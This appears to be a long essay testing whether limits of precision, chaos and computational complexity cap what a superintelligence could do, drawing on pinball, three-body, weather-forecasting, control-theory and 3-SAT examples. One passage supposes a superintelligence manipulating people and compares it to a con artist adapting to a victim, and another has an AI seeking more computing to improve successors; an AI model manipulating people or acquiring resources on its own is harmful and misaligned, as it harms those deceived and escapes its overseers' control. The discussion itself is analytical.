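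Engineers used to get by with far fewer digits. In 1776 Matthew Boulton, James Watt's business partner, was delighted with a steam-engine cylinder that was 50 inches across and true to within the thickness of an old shilling, about a millimetre, which is about three digits. Boulton could have argued, as the poster does, that more precision would be pointless, and he would have been right about the steam engines of the time. The need for mirrors accurate to ten digits came later, with the manufacture of microchips.

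Physicists have achieved greater precision than the chip makers. LIGO, a pair of observatories in the United States, detects gravitational waves, which are ripples in space from events such as black hole collisions. Each observatory has two arms 4 km long, and LIGO's *Facts* puts the smallest change in length it can detect at a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. The rule gives 22 digits, six more than NASA uses to navigate spacecraft.

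LIGO's physicists measure the difference between the lengths of its two arms, without knowing either length to 22 digits. They send laser light along both arms and let the returning beams almost cancel, so that the remaining light depends only on that difference. As with the shopper, a good choice of what to measure greatly reduced the number of digits anyone had to record. It was far from obvious that this would work, because much of the necessary technology did not exist when the US National Science Foundation funded LIGO in the early 1990s.

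LIGO's tolerance is also hard to state, because a more sensitive detector can always pick up fainter or more distant collisions. *All-sky search for long-duration gravitational-wave transients* (2025) reports that, between the third observing run and the first part of the fourth, the range for detecting colliding neutron stars increased by about 30% at one observatory and 15% at the other. The volume of space within range grows as the cube of the range, so the observatories could search about 2.2 and 1.5 times as much space, respectively.

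Clocks are improving even faster. The Centre for Quantum Technologies' *Singapore scientists build world’s most accurate atomic clock* (2026) describes two clocks that each keep time with a single electrically charged lutetium atom. TechRadar's *Tiny Asian country beats China, USA to world's most accurate clock* gives their uncertainties as 1.2 and 1.3 parts in 10¹⁹, or about one second in 264 billion years. The best earlier figures were 5.5 parts in 10¹⁹, from an American clock in July 2025, and 4.4 parts, from a Chinese one in February 2026. The new figures come from the Singapore team's own tally of everything that could disturb the clocks. *Lu+ optical frequency references with accuracy verified at the 19th digit* (2025) reports a less precise direct check, in which the two clocks agreed to within 5.7 parts in 10¹⁹ after 200 hours.

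This accuracy is pointless for keeping appointments, but it lets a clock detect tiny differences in height, or changes in gravity caused by rock and water moving underground. Gravity makes a clock run faster the higher it is. Near the Earth's surface, raising a clock by a height h speeds it up by a fraction gh/c², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and c is the speed of light. For one millimetre, that fraction is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Built the World’s Most Accurate Clock*, comparing the two lutetium clocks could reveal a height difference of 5 mm. A few more digits have thus given clocks a new use, and in physics finer measurements have sometimes revealed new laws.

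| What somebody makes, measures or calculates | Size | Tolerance | Digits, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw | 6 mm | 0.1 mm | 2 |
| Steam-engine cylinder, 1776 | 1.3 m | about 1 mm | 3 |
| Household mirror, enlarged to the size of Germany | 850 km | 5 m | 5 |
| Chip-making mirror, enlarged in the same way | 850 km | 0.1 mm | 10 |
| Circle beyond Voyager 1 | 200 billion km | 1.5 cm | 16 |
| Lutetium clock | 264 billion years | 1 second | 19 |
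| Change in a LIGO arm | 4 km | 1/10,000 of a proton | 22 |
| Observable universe, to a hydrogen atom | 2.7 × 10²⁷ m | 10⁻¹⁰ m | 37 |
| Observable universe, to a Planck length | 2.7 × 10²⁷ m | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 62 |

The table supports the poster's argument more than the history does. Tolerances have tightened enormously since 1776, but the best instruments today are still 40 digits short of the table's last row. If the difficulty of a task depended on how many digits it needed, there would be a foreseeable limit to what intelligence could usefully do.

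### Digits and insight

The poster assumes something like this when comparing further gains in intelligence to calculating pi beyond 60 digits. But calculating more digits means running a known procedure for longer, and the history of pi shows that this has little to do with finding a better procedure.

Ludolph van Ceulen, who died in 1610, spent years calculating pi to 35 decimals. He used Archimedes' method of fitting a circle between two polygons, and his polygons had 2⁶² sides. Rayman's example of the universe and the hydrogen atom requires only two more decimals, so mathematicians already had nearly all the useful digits of pi four centuries ago.

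Mathematicians found much faster ways to calculate pi. A series usually named after Gottfried Leibniz, 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + ..., needs about two quadrillion terms to give the 15 decimals that NASA uses. John Machin's formula, published in 1706, needs 14 terms. The formula that the brothers David and Gregory Chudnovsky found in the 1980s, which was used to set the recent records, needs two. A computer a thousand times faster, using Leibniz's series, could add a thousand times as many terms in the same time but would gain only three digits.

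Other discoveries about pi produced no digits. Johann Lambert proved in the 1760s that pi isn't a ratio of two whole numbers. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved a stronger result, which implies that nobody can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. People had been trying to do that since ancient Greece, and no list of digits, however long, could have shown that it was impossible.

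In most hard problems, people still lack digits they would use. Physicists using the fast LDA method, for example, often get even the first digit of a band gap wrong, and getting two right would be very useful to them. Someone defending the argument could point to pi, where faster formulas only deliver digits that nobody needs, but pi is unusual in this respect.

Manufacturing has the same mismatch between digits and effort. A laptop calculates ten digits of pi in far less than a second, but ZEISS and its partners needed more than 20 years of research before they could use mirrors accurate to ten digits to manufacture chips. The economist Noah Smith argues in Asia Times that nobody could write down how ZEISS makes the mirrors, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread among many employees. He may be exaggerating, but nobody would learn much about that skill from the number of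 digits in the result.

Today's AI models are themselves evidence against using digits as a measure of reasoning, since they calculate with remarkably few. A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and spends most of its time multiplying and adding them. Scientific software usually stores each number in 64 bits, which gives about 16 decimal digits. AI developers commonly use the following formats instead:

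| Format | Bits per number | Decimal digits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Standard double precision | 64 | about 16 |
| bfloat16 | 16 | between 2 and 3 |
| 8-bit floating point (E4M3) | 8 | about 1 |
| 4-bit floating point (E2M1) | 4 | less than 1 |

The 4-bit format can represent only eight sizes of number: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. To cover a wider range, a common version called MXFP4 divides the weights into groups of 32 and gives each group a shared 8-bit scale, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight. OpenAI used MXFP4 for most of the weights in gpt-oss, the models it released for anyone to download in August 2025. The larger one has about 117 billion weights.

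Developers have also used low precision to train models, even though small errors could build up over trillions of calculations. The Chinese company DeepSeek did most of the multiplications for training its V3 model in 8 bits. It reported in 2024 that in its tests, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a comparable bfloat16 model's. It kept the running totals and a few sensitive parts of the model at higher precision because rounding there would do the most damage.

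Such coarse numbers work because each result is a sum of thousands of products, and the rounding errors are partly random, so they tend to cancel. The model's ability is also spread over all its weights, so no single weight has to be very accurate. A model does get worse if its developers round the weights too coarsely. But a developer who stored every weight of a finished model in 64 bits rather than 16 would use four times the memory and get practically the same answers.

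Premise 2 is therefore right about precision. A task with a fixed tolerance has a last useful digit, and for anything people measure, that digit comes within a few dozen places. Premise 3 also requires the number of digits to indicate how much reasoning a task takes. But nobody knows whether White can force a win in chess, even though the yes-or-no answer would fit in a single binary digit.

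## Chaotic systems, where the digits needed keep growing

The one large exception to premise 2 is forecasting chaotic systems, where small differences in the starting state grow exponentially with time. Even with a fixed error tolerance, forecasting further ahead takes more digits, so there is no point at which extra digits stop being useful.

A short calculation shows how fast the digits run out. Suppose a forecaster starts with an error d and errors grow at a rate λ. After a time t, the error is d × exp(λt). The forecast fails when this reaches the tolerance T, which happens at

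t = ln(T / d) / λ.

If T is as large as the system's ordinary variation, t is the *prediction horizon*, and a forecast beyond it is no better than a guess from long-run averages. Because t depends on the logarithm of the starting error, each extra decimal digit of precision in the starting measurement adds the same amount of time, about 2.3/λ, even though the fiftieth digit is much harder to get than the first.

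### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) applies this to the top of a pinball table, where the ball bounces between three round disks. The simplified version has no slope or friction, and the player tries to keep the ball among the disks for as long as possible. The disks have a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between them is 5 cm.

Two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance d apart. They hit the curved edge of a disk of radius R at slightly different points, where the surface faces in directions that differ by at least d/R. Reflection doubles that difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. After crossing the gap of length L, they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is 5d for these sizes.

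Each collision therefore multiplies an error by at least five, and twelve collisions multiply it by about 244 million. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 2.4 cm. If one of the two balls now hits a disk in the middle, the other misses it completely. With fivefold growth, an extra digit buys only 1.4 more collisions:

| Accuracy of the starting position | Collisions before the error reaches 2 cm, rounded |
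|---|---|
| 1 mm | 2 |
| 1 thousandth of a mm | 6 |
| Width of an atom | 12 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ m | 22 |
| Planck length | 47 |

Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 collisions, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle forbids placing the ball more accurately than the width of an atom. This isn't quite right, because the principle limits how precisely anyone can know an object's position and speed together, and that limit is much weaker for heavy objects. For an 80-gram steel ball, it allows an accuracy of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, and LIGO already detects smaller movements in its mirrors. In practice, heat and the roughness of the disks would spoil the forecast much sooner. But Heninger's broader conclusion that the forecast has a short limit holds even at 10⁻¹⁷ metres. The horizon grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy, so placing the ball ten million times more accurately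 extends it from 12 collisions to 22.

The same thing happens with a purely mathematical example in *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper that uses chaos to argue against fears of superintelligence. It starts with the number 0.5 and repeatedly squares it and subtracts 1.9. Someone who gets the starting number wrong by 10⁻¹⁰ can predict the sequence for 49 steps. Making the error a million times smaller extends this to 74 steps, or about four more steps for each extra digit. At that rate, an error of one Planck length (taking the numbers as metres) should allow just over 150 steps, which is roughly what the paper found.

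The paper concludes that superintelligent machines might have abilities "minimally, if at all, greater" than ours. But it also points out that a machine able to predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading.

### Three black holes and the Planck length

Three bodies attracting each other by gravity are enough to produce chaos. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, measured how many digits such systems need. Newton's laws work equally well backwards in time, so a simulation run forwards and then backwards for the same length of time should return the bodies to where they started. If it doesn't, numerical errors have grown large enough to change the outcome.

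The astronomers took 1,212 arrangements of three equal masses and released them from rest. They followed each trio until one body escaped for good, leaving the other two orbiting each other, and then ran the calculation backward. They repeated this while tightening the error they allowed from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷⁰, carrying about 300 decimal places throughout. The average run took seven hours and the longest took a month.

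With roughly the accuracy of ordinary 16-digit arithmetic, about half of the trios failed to return. The failures then became rarer, but very slowly. If ε is the allowed error and f the fraction that fail, the results fit

log₁₀ f = 0.029 × log₁₀ ε + 0.15.

Ten more digits therefore only halve the number of failures. Boekholt and colleagues applied the formula to three black holes, each a million times as massive as the Sun and about a parsec (3.3 light years) from the others. A parsec is about 10⁵¹ Planck lengths, and for 10⁻⁵¹ the formula gives just under 5%. So up to 5% of these trios, which they call "fundamentally unpredictable", would need their positions specified more finely than a Planck length.

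That figure is for trios with no overall rotation, and other starting conditions might give a different figure. It also assumes that the Planck length is a real limit, which nobody has tested. The other 95% are hardly easier in practice, because no astronomer will ever know a black hole's position to 40 digits.

The planets of our solar system are chaotic too, but errors in their positions take about five million years to grow by a factor of e, or 2.7. One extra digit of precision in the starting positions therefore extends the forecast by more than 11 million years. Every chaotic system has a limit on how far ahead it can be predicted, but whether that limit matters depends on how fast errors grow.

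### Weather, where more digits may not help at all

In principle, a pinball player with unlimited digits of precision could predict any number of bounces. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that some fluids can't be predicted this way. He argued that within a fixed time, two almost identical states of such a fluid come to differ as much as two states picked at random, and that reducing the initial difference can't extend this time indefinitely.

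The reason is that air moves in eddies of many sizes, and the small ones change faster. An error in the small eddies spoils the forecast for eddies twice as large, then for eddies twice as large again, until it reaches whole weather systems. If we observe the air in finer detail, the error starts in smaller eddies and needs one more step to reach the weather systems. But that step takes less time than the next one, because smaller eddies change faster.

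ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017) gives the mathematics. Let k be the wavenumber, which is large for small eddies, and E(k) the energy of the motion at that wavenumber. The time an error takes to climb from one size of eddy to the next is about

τ(k) = k^(−3/2) × E(k)^(−1/2).

If the energy falls off as k⁻ᵖ, halving the size of the eddies multiplies this time by r = 2^(−(3−p)/2). When the steps start from the largest eddies, which take a time τ₀, the total is

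τ₀ × (1 + r + r² + r³ + ...) = τ₀ / (1 − r),

as long as r is less than 1, which means that p is less than 3. In ordinary turbulence p is 5/3, so r is 0.63 and the total is 2.7 × τ₀.

Suppose, for illustration, that the largest step takes five days. The next three take 3.1, 2.0 and 1.3 days, so observing four sizes of eddy allows forecasts for 11.4 days. Observing every smaller size as well adds only 2.1 days. But if the instruments have to fill the air in all three dimensions, each halving of the distance between them requires eight times as many.

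When p equals 3, the steps all take the same time and the sum has no limit, which brings back ordinary chaos. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes the main objection to Lorenz's model, which is that he emphasised results with p equal to 5/3 even for large weather systems, although both theory and observation fit 3 better at that size. The sum still converges if p is below 3 for the small eddies, as measurements of the atmosphere suggest it is. But the large eddies contribute much of the total, so the objection affects how long the limit is.

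Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied sets of slightly different simulations of two winter storms and found that the initial errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggested that storm forecasts may often fail because of errors in the large-scale pattern, and not only because of errors that spread from the smallest eddies. If so, better observations of large patterns could still improve forecasts considerably before the smallest eddies become the limit. Lorenz (1975) also cautioned that the theory guaranteeing that predictability decays "says nothing about the rate of decay".

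### How far ahead forecasters can see

The rule that nobody can forecast the weather more than two weeks ahead comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, according to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025), though people often credit Lorenz. Charney's group used an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. More recent estimates are a little longer. One study found that starting with a tenth of today's error would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Simulations that include storm clouds put the limit at about 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics, and averaging many forecasts can extend it to about 23.

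Heninger and Johnson say that actual weather forecasts become useless after about ten days. Forecasts have improved at a roughly steady pace, they note, and they guess that this is because exponentially more computing power has been applied to an exponentially harder problem. On these figures, a superintelligence could perhaps add a week or two, which would be valuable to farmers and airlines but far short of the unlimited prediction Laplace imagined.

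Vonich and Hakim then tested whether the limit exists. They used GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on decades of past weather. Because GraphCast is a neural network, a computer can calculate how each error in a forecast depends on each number in the starting state. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error. They repeated these steps hundreds of times for each starting time.

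The adjustments reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In a smaller set that the researchers adjusted over 32 days, a forecast for day 15 was about as accurate as an ordinary forecast for day 5. The pressure patterns stayed usefully close to the real ones for 27.5 days, and some detectable skill lasted for 33. Longer forecasts also needed more digits. With 32-bit numbers, the researchers stopped at 14 days because going further required adjustments too fine for the format, so they had to switch to 64 bits.

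None of these was a real forecast, since the method requires data on the weather it is supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim still argue that if a model can accurately simulate a month of weather from some starting state, the atmosphere is probably predictable for at least that long at large scales. But the adjustments might instead have been compensating for GraphCast's errors. When the researchers gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a model with a different design, the error on day four fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

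A follow-up makes this worry more serious. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and adjusted the model separately for each of 36 dates. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. A good fit to past weather therefore can't show whether the error came from the starting state or the model.

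They next adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. GraphCast's gain from the new starting states alone fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%, so most of the original gain had been specific to GraphCast. The researchers now say that their results make it less certain that the 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer natural limit. I am at least as doubtful. Nobody has ruled out a limit of a month, but the experiments give only weak support for it.

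AI models may also be unsuited to this test. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) examined four recent ones and found that they correctly spread errors to larger scales but struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. That growth produces Lorenz's limit, so a model without it could easily make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Vonich and Hakim (2025) suggest instead that small errors may have little effect on large weather systems. Meteorologists haven't settled the matter. AI has clearly improved speed, as these models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional ones.

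### Does chaos put a ceiling on a superintelligence?

Heninger and Johnson build a general argument on results like these. Some uncertainty can't be removed, because instruments have finite precision, no system is completely isolated, and heat and quantum effects disturb everything at small scales. Chaos magnifies that uncertainty until it affects things people care about. Beyond that point nobody can predict the system reliably, and planning depends on prediction. Chaotic systems therefore offer diminishing returns to intelligence, up to a limit that no amount of thinking can raise. The argument is sound as one about prediction, and the pinball table shows how low the limit can be.

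The two authors are less sure about the human brain. They report that single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in living sense organs can all behave chaotically, although each can also behave regularly. They don't know whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or whether some regular stage stops atom-sized disturbances from growing large enough to change what a person does. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. In that case, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people, because it couldn't always foresee their reactions. A working computer copy of a brain would also be harder to make, because programmers might have to simulate proteins or even atoms instead of whole neurons.

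Manipulation seems to me the weaker of these two examples. A con artist can watch the victim's face and change the story when it isn't working, so they don't need to predict everything the victim will say. An advertiser can find out which of two advertisements sells more without knowing what any particular customer will do.

Whether chaos prevents copying a brain depends on what the copy is for. Chaos would soon make the copy's thoughts differ from the original's, but the original's own thoughts would also differ if it were restarted with slightly different noise. A copy that only had to think like a person might manage with random noise of the right kind. Heninger and Johnson would answer that this works only if the noise has stable statistics, and nobody knows whether the brain's noise does.

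The wider argument also proves too much if it goes straight from "chaos is common" to "planning doesn't work", because humans live among the same chaotic systems and still build bridges, run airlines and land probes on other planets. They do it by finding and relying on the predictable parts of the world. To show that a superintelligence could do little better, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all of those parts, without implying that human science is about to stop. Chaos theory provides no such evidence. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, makes the same point about limits to prediction in general.

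Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that there are undoubtedly many tasks with ample headroom. Chaos also doesn't prevent people from becoming experts. Sotala reproduces psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions by how well their members perform, and weather forecasters are among the good performers. They face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right.

Much can also remain predictable after the details are lost. In the black hole study, the same starting arrangement often gave very different results at low and high accuracy. But when Boekholt and colleagues compared the distribution of the trios' lifetimes before breaking up, they couldn't statistically distinguish the results for an allowed error of 10⁻⁶ from those for 10⁻⁷⁰. Someone who wanted only that distribution wouldn't have needed the extra 64 digits. Similarly, the umbrella owner can choose sensibly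 without a forecast by knowing how often it rains.

Heninger and Johnson accept this for simple chaotic systems and think a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. They add that in some systems the statistics themselves drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started. Past averages are then a poor guide, and it isn't obvious how much better a smarter reasoner would do.

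### Steering what nobody can predict

Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on its handle will fall, but a child can keep it upright by watching it and moving a hand. Although the broom isn't chaotic, small errors grow exponentially, which is also what makes chaotic systems hard to predict. Control engineers have worked out exactly how much information it takes to keep a system with this kind of error growth within bounds.

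Suppose an error grows fivefold at each step, as in pinball, and a controller knows that it lies somewhere in a range of width W. One step later the range is 5W wide. The controller now takes a measurement of R bits, which can distinguish 2ᴿ cases, so it narrows the range to 5W/2ᴿ. The controller then applies a push that moves the middle of this range back to the target. The range stays bounded from step to step only if 2ᴿ is at least 5, which means that

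R ≥ log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits per step.

Two bits are too few, because the range would still grow by a quarter each time. Three are more than enough, and alternating between two and three also works, since the range shrinks to 25/32 of its width over every two steps. This is the simplest case of the *data-rate theorem*. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that when errors in a linear system can grow in several independent directions, the number of bits needed per step is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of all the growth factors greater than one. Directions in which errors shrink by themselves need no bits. In practice, a controller needs slightly more than the minimum to recover from disturbances.

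Predicting 100 collisions from the start would require about 70 digits more than the tolerance itself, so the starting error would have to be as small as about 10⁻⁷² metres, far below the Planck length. Steering through them takes just as much information in total, about 232 bits, but the controller collects it a little at a time, and each measurement only has to distinguish about five positions. Such coarse measurements are enough because the collisions magnify differences that were far too small to see at the start.

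The theorem has conditions, and most failures of steering come from breaking one of them:

- **The measurements must keep up.** If the link between sensor and controller is noisy, *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that each growing direction needs its own reliable stream of messages. Delay hurts as well, since every step of waiting multiplies the error by five.
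- **The push must be strong enough.** If the largest available push is U, an error bigger than U/4 grows by more than the push can remove, and the controller never gets it back.
- **The controller must know roughly what a push will do.** If the growth factor could be anywhere between four and six, the controller has to be ready for six, which takes almost 2.6 bits.

The simple formula also holds only for small deviations from a chosen path. In a nonlinear system, bringing the state back to a point from anywhere can be much harder than keeping it near that point.

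Heninger's game fails the second condition because the flippers can't reach the ball while it is among the disks, so no measurement, however precise, would help the player there. But he also describes how professional players catch the ball on a flipper, hold it, and shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. Each catch erases the accumulated error. The limit on predicting bounces therefore doesn't show how high a score is possible, and a machine playing for a high score would copy the professionals.

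Steering can even take less effort in a chaotic system, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect later. In the early 1980s NASA used this to redirect ISEE-3, a spacecraft already in space on another mission, to a comet. Its engineers took it past the Moon five times, and a slight change of course before each pass became a big one afterwards. The spacecraft reached the comet in 1985 using only its leftover fuel.

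The engineers could aim each pass because they could predict its result. That method wouldn't work on the weather three months ahead. A tiny disturbance today would probably change that weather completely, but nobody could tell whether the change would be for better or worse, because the effect lies beyond the forecast horizon. Steering the atmosphere continuously would mean measuring and pushing it in a huge number of directions at once, with pushes strong enough to affect a storm. A superintelligence with ordinary instruments could neither measure nor push the atmosphere this way, so it would have to prepare for bad weather instead of preventing it.

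## Problems that are finite but too large to search

Forecasters of chaotic systems run short of data, but with other problems a reasoner can know every relevant fact exactly and still fail, because there are too many possibilities to check. These problems are the clearest test of premise 3, that some attainable intelligence can overcome the difficulty of any practical task.

### Easy to check, hard to find

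Suppose you are choosing guests for a dinner and have to respect three conditions:

- Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away.
- Ann stays away, or Carol comes, or Dan comes.
- Bob stays away, or Carol stays away, or Dan stays away.

Inviting only Ann and Dan meets all three conditions. Computer scientists call this kind of puzzle *3-SAT*. Each guest is a *variable* with two possible values, and each condition is a *clause* about at most three variables. The question is whether any choice of values satisfies every clause. With four guests there are 16 possible lists, and each extra guest doubles the number, so n guests give 2ⁿ lists.

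You can check a proposed list quickly by reading through the conditions, however many guests there are. This puts 3-SAT in *NP*, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" when given a solution. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve that quickly without being given a solution.

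Every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into 3-SAT. These problems include many kinds of timetabling and the travelling salesman problem, which asks whether a round trip through a list of cities can be shorter than a given length. A quick method for 3-SAT would therefore give a quick method for all of them, and P would equal NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

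Mathematicians have proved that a few problems have no quick general solution. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that the time needed to play perfect chess grows exponentially with the size of the board, so no intelligence will ever find a quick method that works for every size. The proof doesn't establish how hard chess is on the ordinary board, because theorems of this kind only describe how difficulty grows with size.

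### A computer the size of the universe

To see which finite problems are out of reach, we need to know how much computing is possible. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory in 1981. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter in a sphere with a radius of 10 cm, this comes to about 3 × 10⁴² bits.

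Quantum mechanics also limits computing speed. A system with energy E can pass through at most 4E/h clearly different states per second, where h is Planck's constant. Seth Lloyd used this in 2000 to calculate that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, and only if it turned all its mass into energy for computing. He applied the same limit to everything astronomers can observe, over its whole history, to get his estimate that the universe has performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations.

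Suppose testing one guest list takes one operation. Trying every possible list would use up all the operations available in the universe at about 400 guests, since 400 guests allow 2⁴⁰⁰ lists, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰.

Better algorithms don't try every list. *An Improved Exponential-Time Algorithm for k-SAT* (Paturi, Pudlák and colleagues, 2005) introduced one called ResolveSat, which first combines clauses to get new ones. For example, "Ann or Bob comes" and "Ann stays away or Carol comes" together imply "Bob or Carol comes". The algorithm then goes through the variables in random order, giving each the value the clauses force, or a random value if they don't force one. If the result breaks a clause, it tries again.

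Even in the hardest cases, the clauses determine at least 61% of the values on average. The algorithm has to guess only the other 39% correctly, so it needs about 2^(0.386n) attempts, or 1.307ⁿ. Later researchers proved that this figure holds for every 3-SAT problem and improved it very slightly. The best result proven before October 2026 was still about the same.

| Computing available | Operations | Variables, trying every assignment | Variables, at 1.307ⁿ steps |
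|---|---|---|---|
| A leading supercomputer (10¹⁸ operations a second) for a year | 3 × 10²⁵ | 85 | 220 |
| A million of them for a year | 3 × 10³¹ | 105 | 270 |
| The observable universe since it began | 10¹²⁰ | 400 | 1,030 |

These figures are slightly too high because each attempt takes more than one operation, but they show that more hardware helps very little. A million supercomputers can handle 20 more variables than one if they try every assignment, and 50 more with the better algorithm. Switching a single supercomputer to the better algorithm adds 135 variables. To reach 1,030 variables by trying every assignment, you would need about 10¹⁹⁰ universes.

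Quantum computers would raise these limits, but by less than the better algorithm does. Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer can search N possibilities in about √N steps, which doubles the number of variables that plain search can handle. A quantum computer using the whole universe could handle about 800 variables by plain search, still fewer than the better algorithm can handle on non-quantum hardware. A quantum version of the better algorithm could handle about 2,060.

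A dinner with 5,000 guests is still a finite problem with short rules and exact data. No known method can guarantee an answer to every such problem, even with all the computing the universe allows. Premises 1 and 2 therefore hold here, but premise 3 fails unless somebody finds a much better method.

### From hard problems to weak machines

Several writers have argued from results like these that a superintelligence would be much less powerful than people expect. The fullest version of this argument comes from two blog posts by Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction author. The writer Gwern Branwen quotes it at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, then rejects it.

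Naam points out that simulating molecules is still hard, even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, because even the fastest and least accurate methods take time that grows as the square of the molecule's size. He suggests that designing minds may be similar. If the difficulty of a design grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. (The figure seems to come from the square root of 2, about 1.41, which is 70% of 2.) One of Naam's readers put several such rules into a spreadsheet, and in almost all of those where difficulty grew faster than intelligence, progress levelled off.

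Gwern replies that an AI could copy itself to make a successor 100% as intelligent with almost no effort. He also points out that the spreadsheet fixes the amount of computing the AI has for each step. Under the same rules, each doubling of intelligence could instead need more computing than the last, and the AI could try to obtain more.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh gives a shorter version of this argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He points out that even exponentially improving computers can't keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster still, and that more speed won't solve a problem that no program can solve. Ed Felten, also a computer scientist, argued in 2018 blog posts that a machine's ability to improve itself doesn't guarantee an explosion of intelligence. His example was computer chess, where ratings had climbed at a fairly steady rate while hardware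 speed grew exponentially.

Walsh's point is correct, but concluding that superintelligence would be weak takes more steps, which Gwern lays out. The first three are that the tasks that matter are in difficult classes such as NP, that anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small, and that the best reasoner will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. The remaining steps are that slightly larger solutions bring slightly larger rewards, and that these have small effects in the long run. Gwern disputes those too, because small advantages can compound, but only his objections to the first three concern difficulty.

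### Why most practical problems are easier

A problem belongs to a difficult class because of its worst cases, and practical cases can be much easier. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, whose programs make plans by translating planning problems into satisfiability problems. A standard satellite-scheduling test produced a problem with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million clauses. Rintanen's program solved it in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to go back and change a guess. The problem had nearly 20,000 times as many variables as it would take for a proven method to exhaust the universe's resources. It was easy because its clauses fit together in a regular way, so each choice settled many others.

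Companies routinely use such programs to check chip designs and software. But according to a lecture from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, some practical problems still make them run for an exponentially long time.

The difficulty of a random 3-SAT problem depends on its ratio of clauses to variables. When the ratio is low, nearly every problem has a solution, and when it is high, nearly none does, so a guess based on the ratio alone is almost always right. Researchers think the hardest random problems lie near a ratio of about 4.27, where the usual answer changes from solvable to unsolvable. Near that ratio, there are enough clauses to make solutions rare but too few to make contradictions obvious.

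People can also settle for a solution that is nearly the best. The largest travelling salesman problem that Gwern mentions as solved exactly has 85,900 cities. By 2007, researchers had found a route for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. They knew this without knowing the shortest route because a separate calculation had proved a minimum length for any route.

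This supports the finite-laws argument, whose second premise is that practical tasks tolerate errors. Here, tolerating a small error turns an apparently hopeless problem into one that people have already solved. A delivery company with an almost perfect route would gain little from a superintelligence that found the perfect one.

But tolerance doesn't always help this much. Suppose every condition on the guest list names three different people, and you invite each person by tossing a coin. A condition fails only if all three coins land the wrong way, so on average you meet seven-eighths of the conditions. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that if P and NP differ, no quick method can guarantee any fixed improvement on seven-eighths, even when every condition can be met. A host who tolerated breaking 10% of the conditions would therefore still face a hard problem in the worst case.

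Gwern also points out that complexity theory leaves out constant factors. Two reasoners can face the same growth in difficulty while one is a thousand times faster because it has better code or special chips. If the work grows as the square of the problem's size, as in Naam's example from chemistry, a machine a million times faster can handle a problem a thousand times larger. For the worst cases of 3-SAT, the same speed-up allows only 50 more variables. Gwern's point therefore answers Naam's example well, but it is weak for problems where the work grows exponentially.

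Changing the problem can avoid the difficulty. Gwern's example is a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a person. Its owner can paint white lines or stick barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always determine its location. The professional pinball player similarly catches the ball instead of predicting its bounces. A reasoner that noticed more of these opportunities would do better than its rivals without solving larger cases of the original problem.

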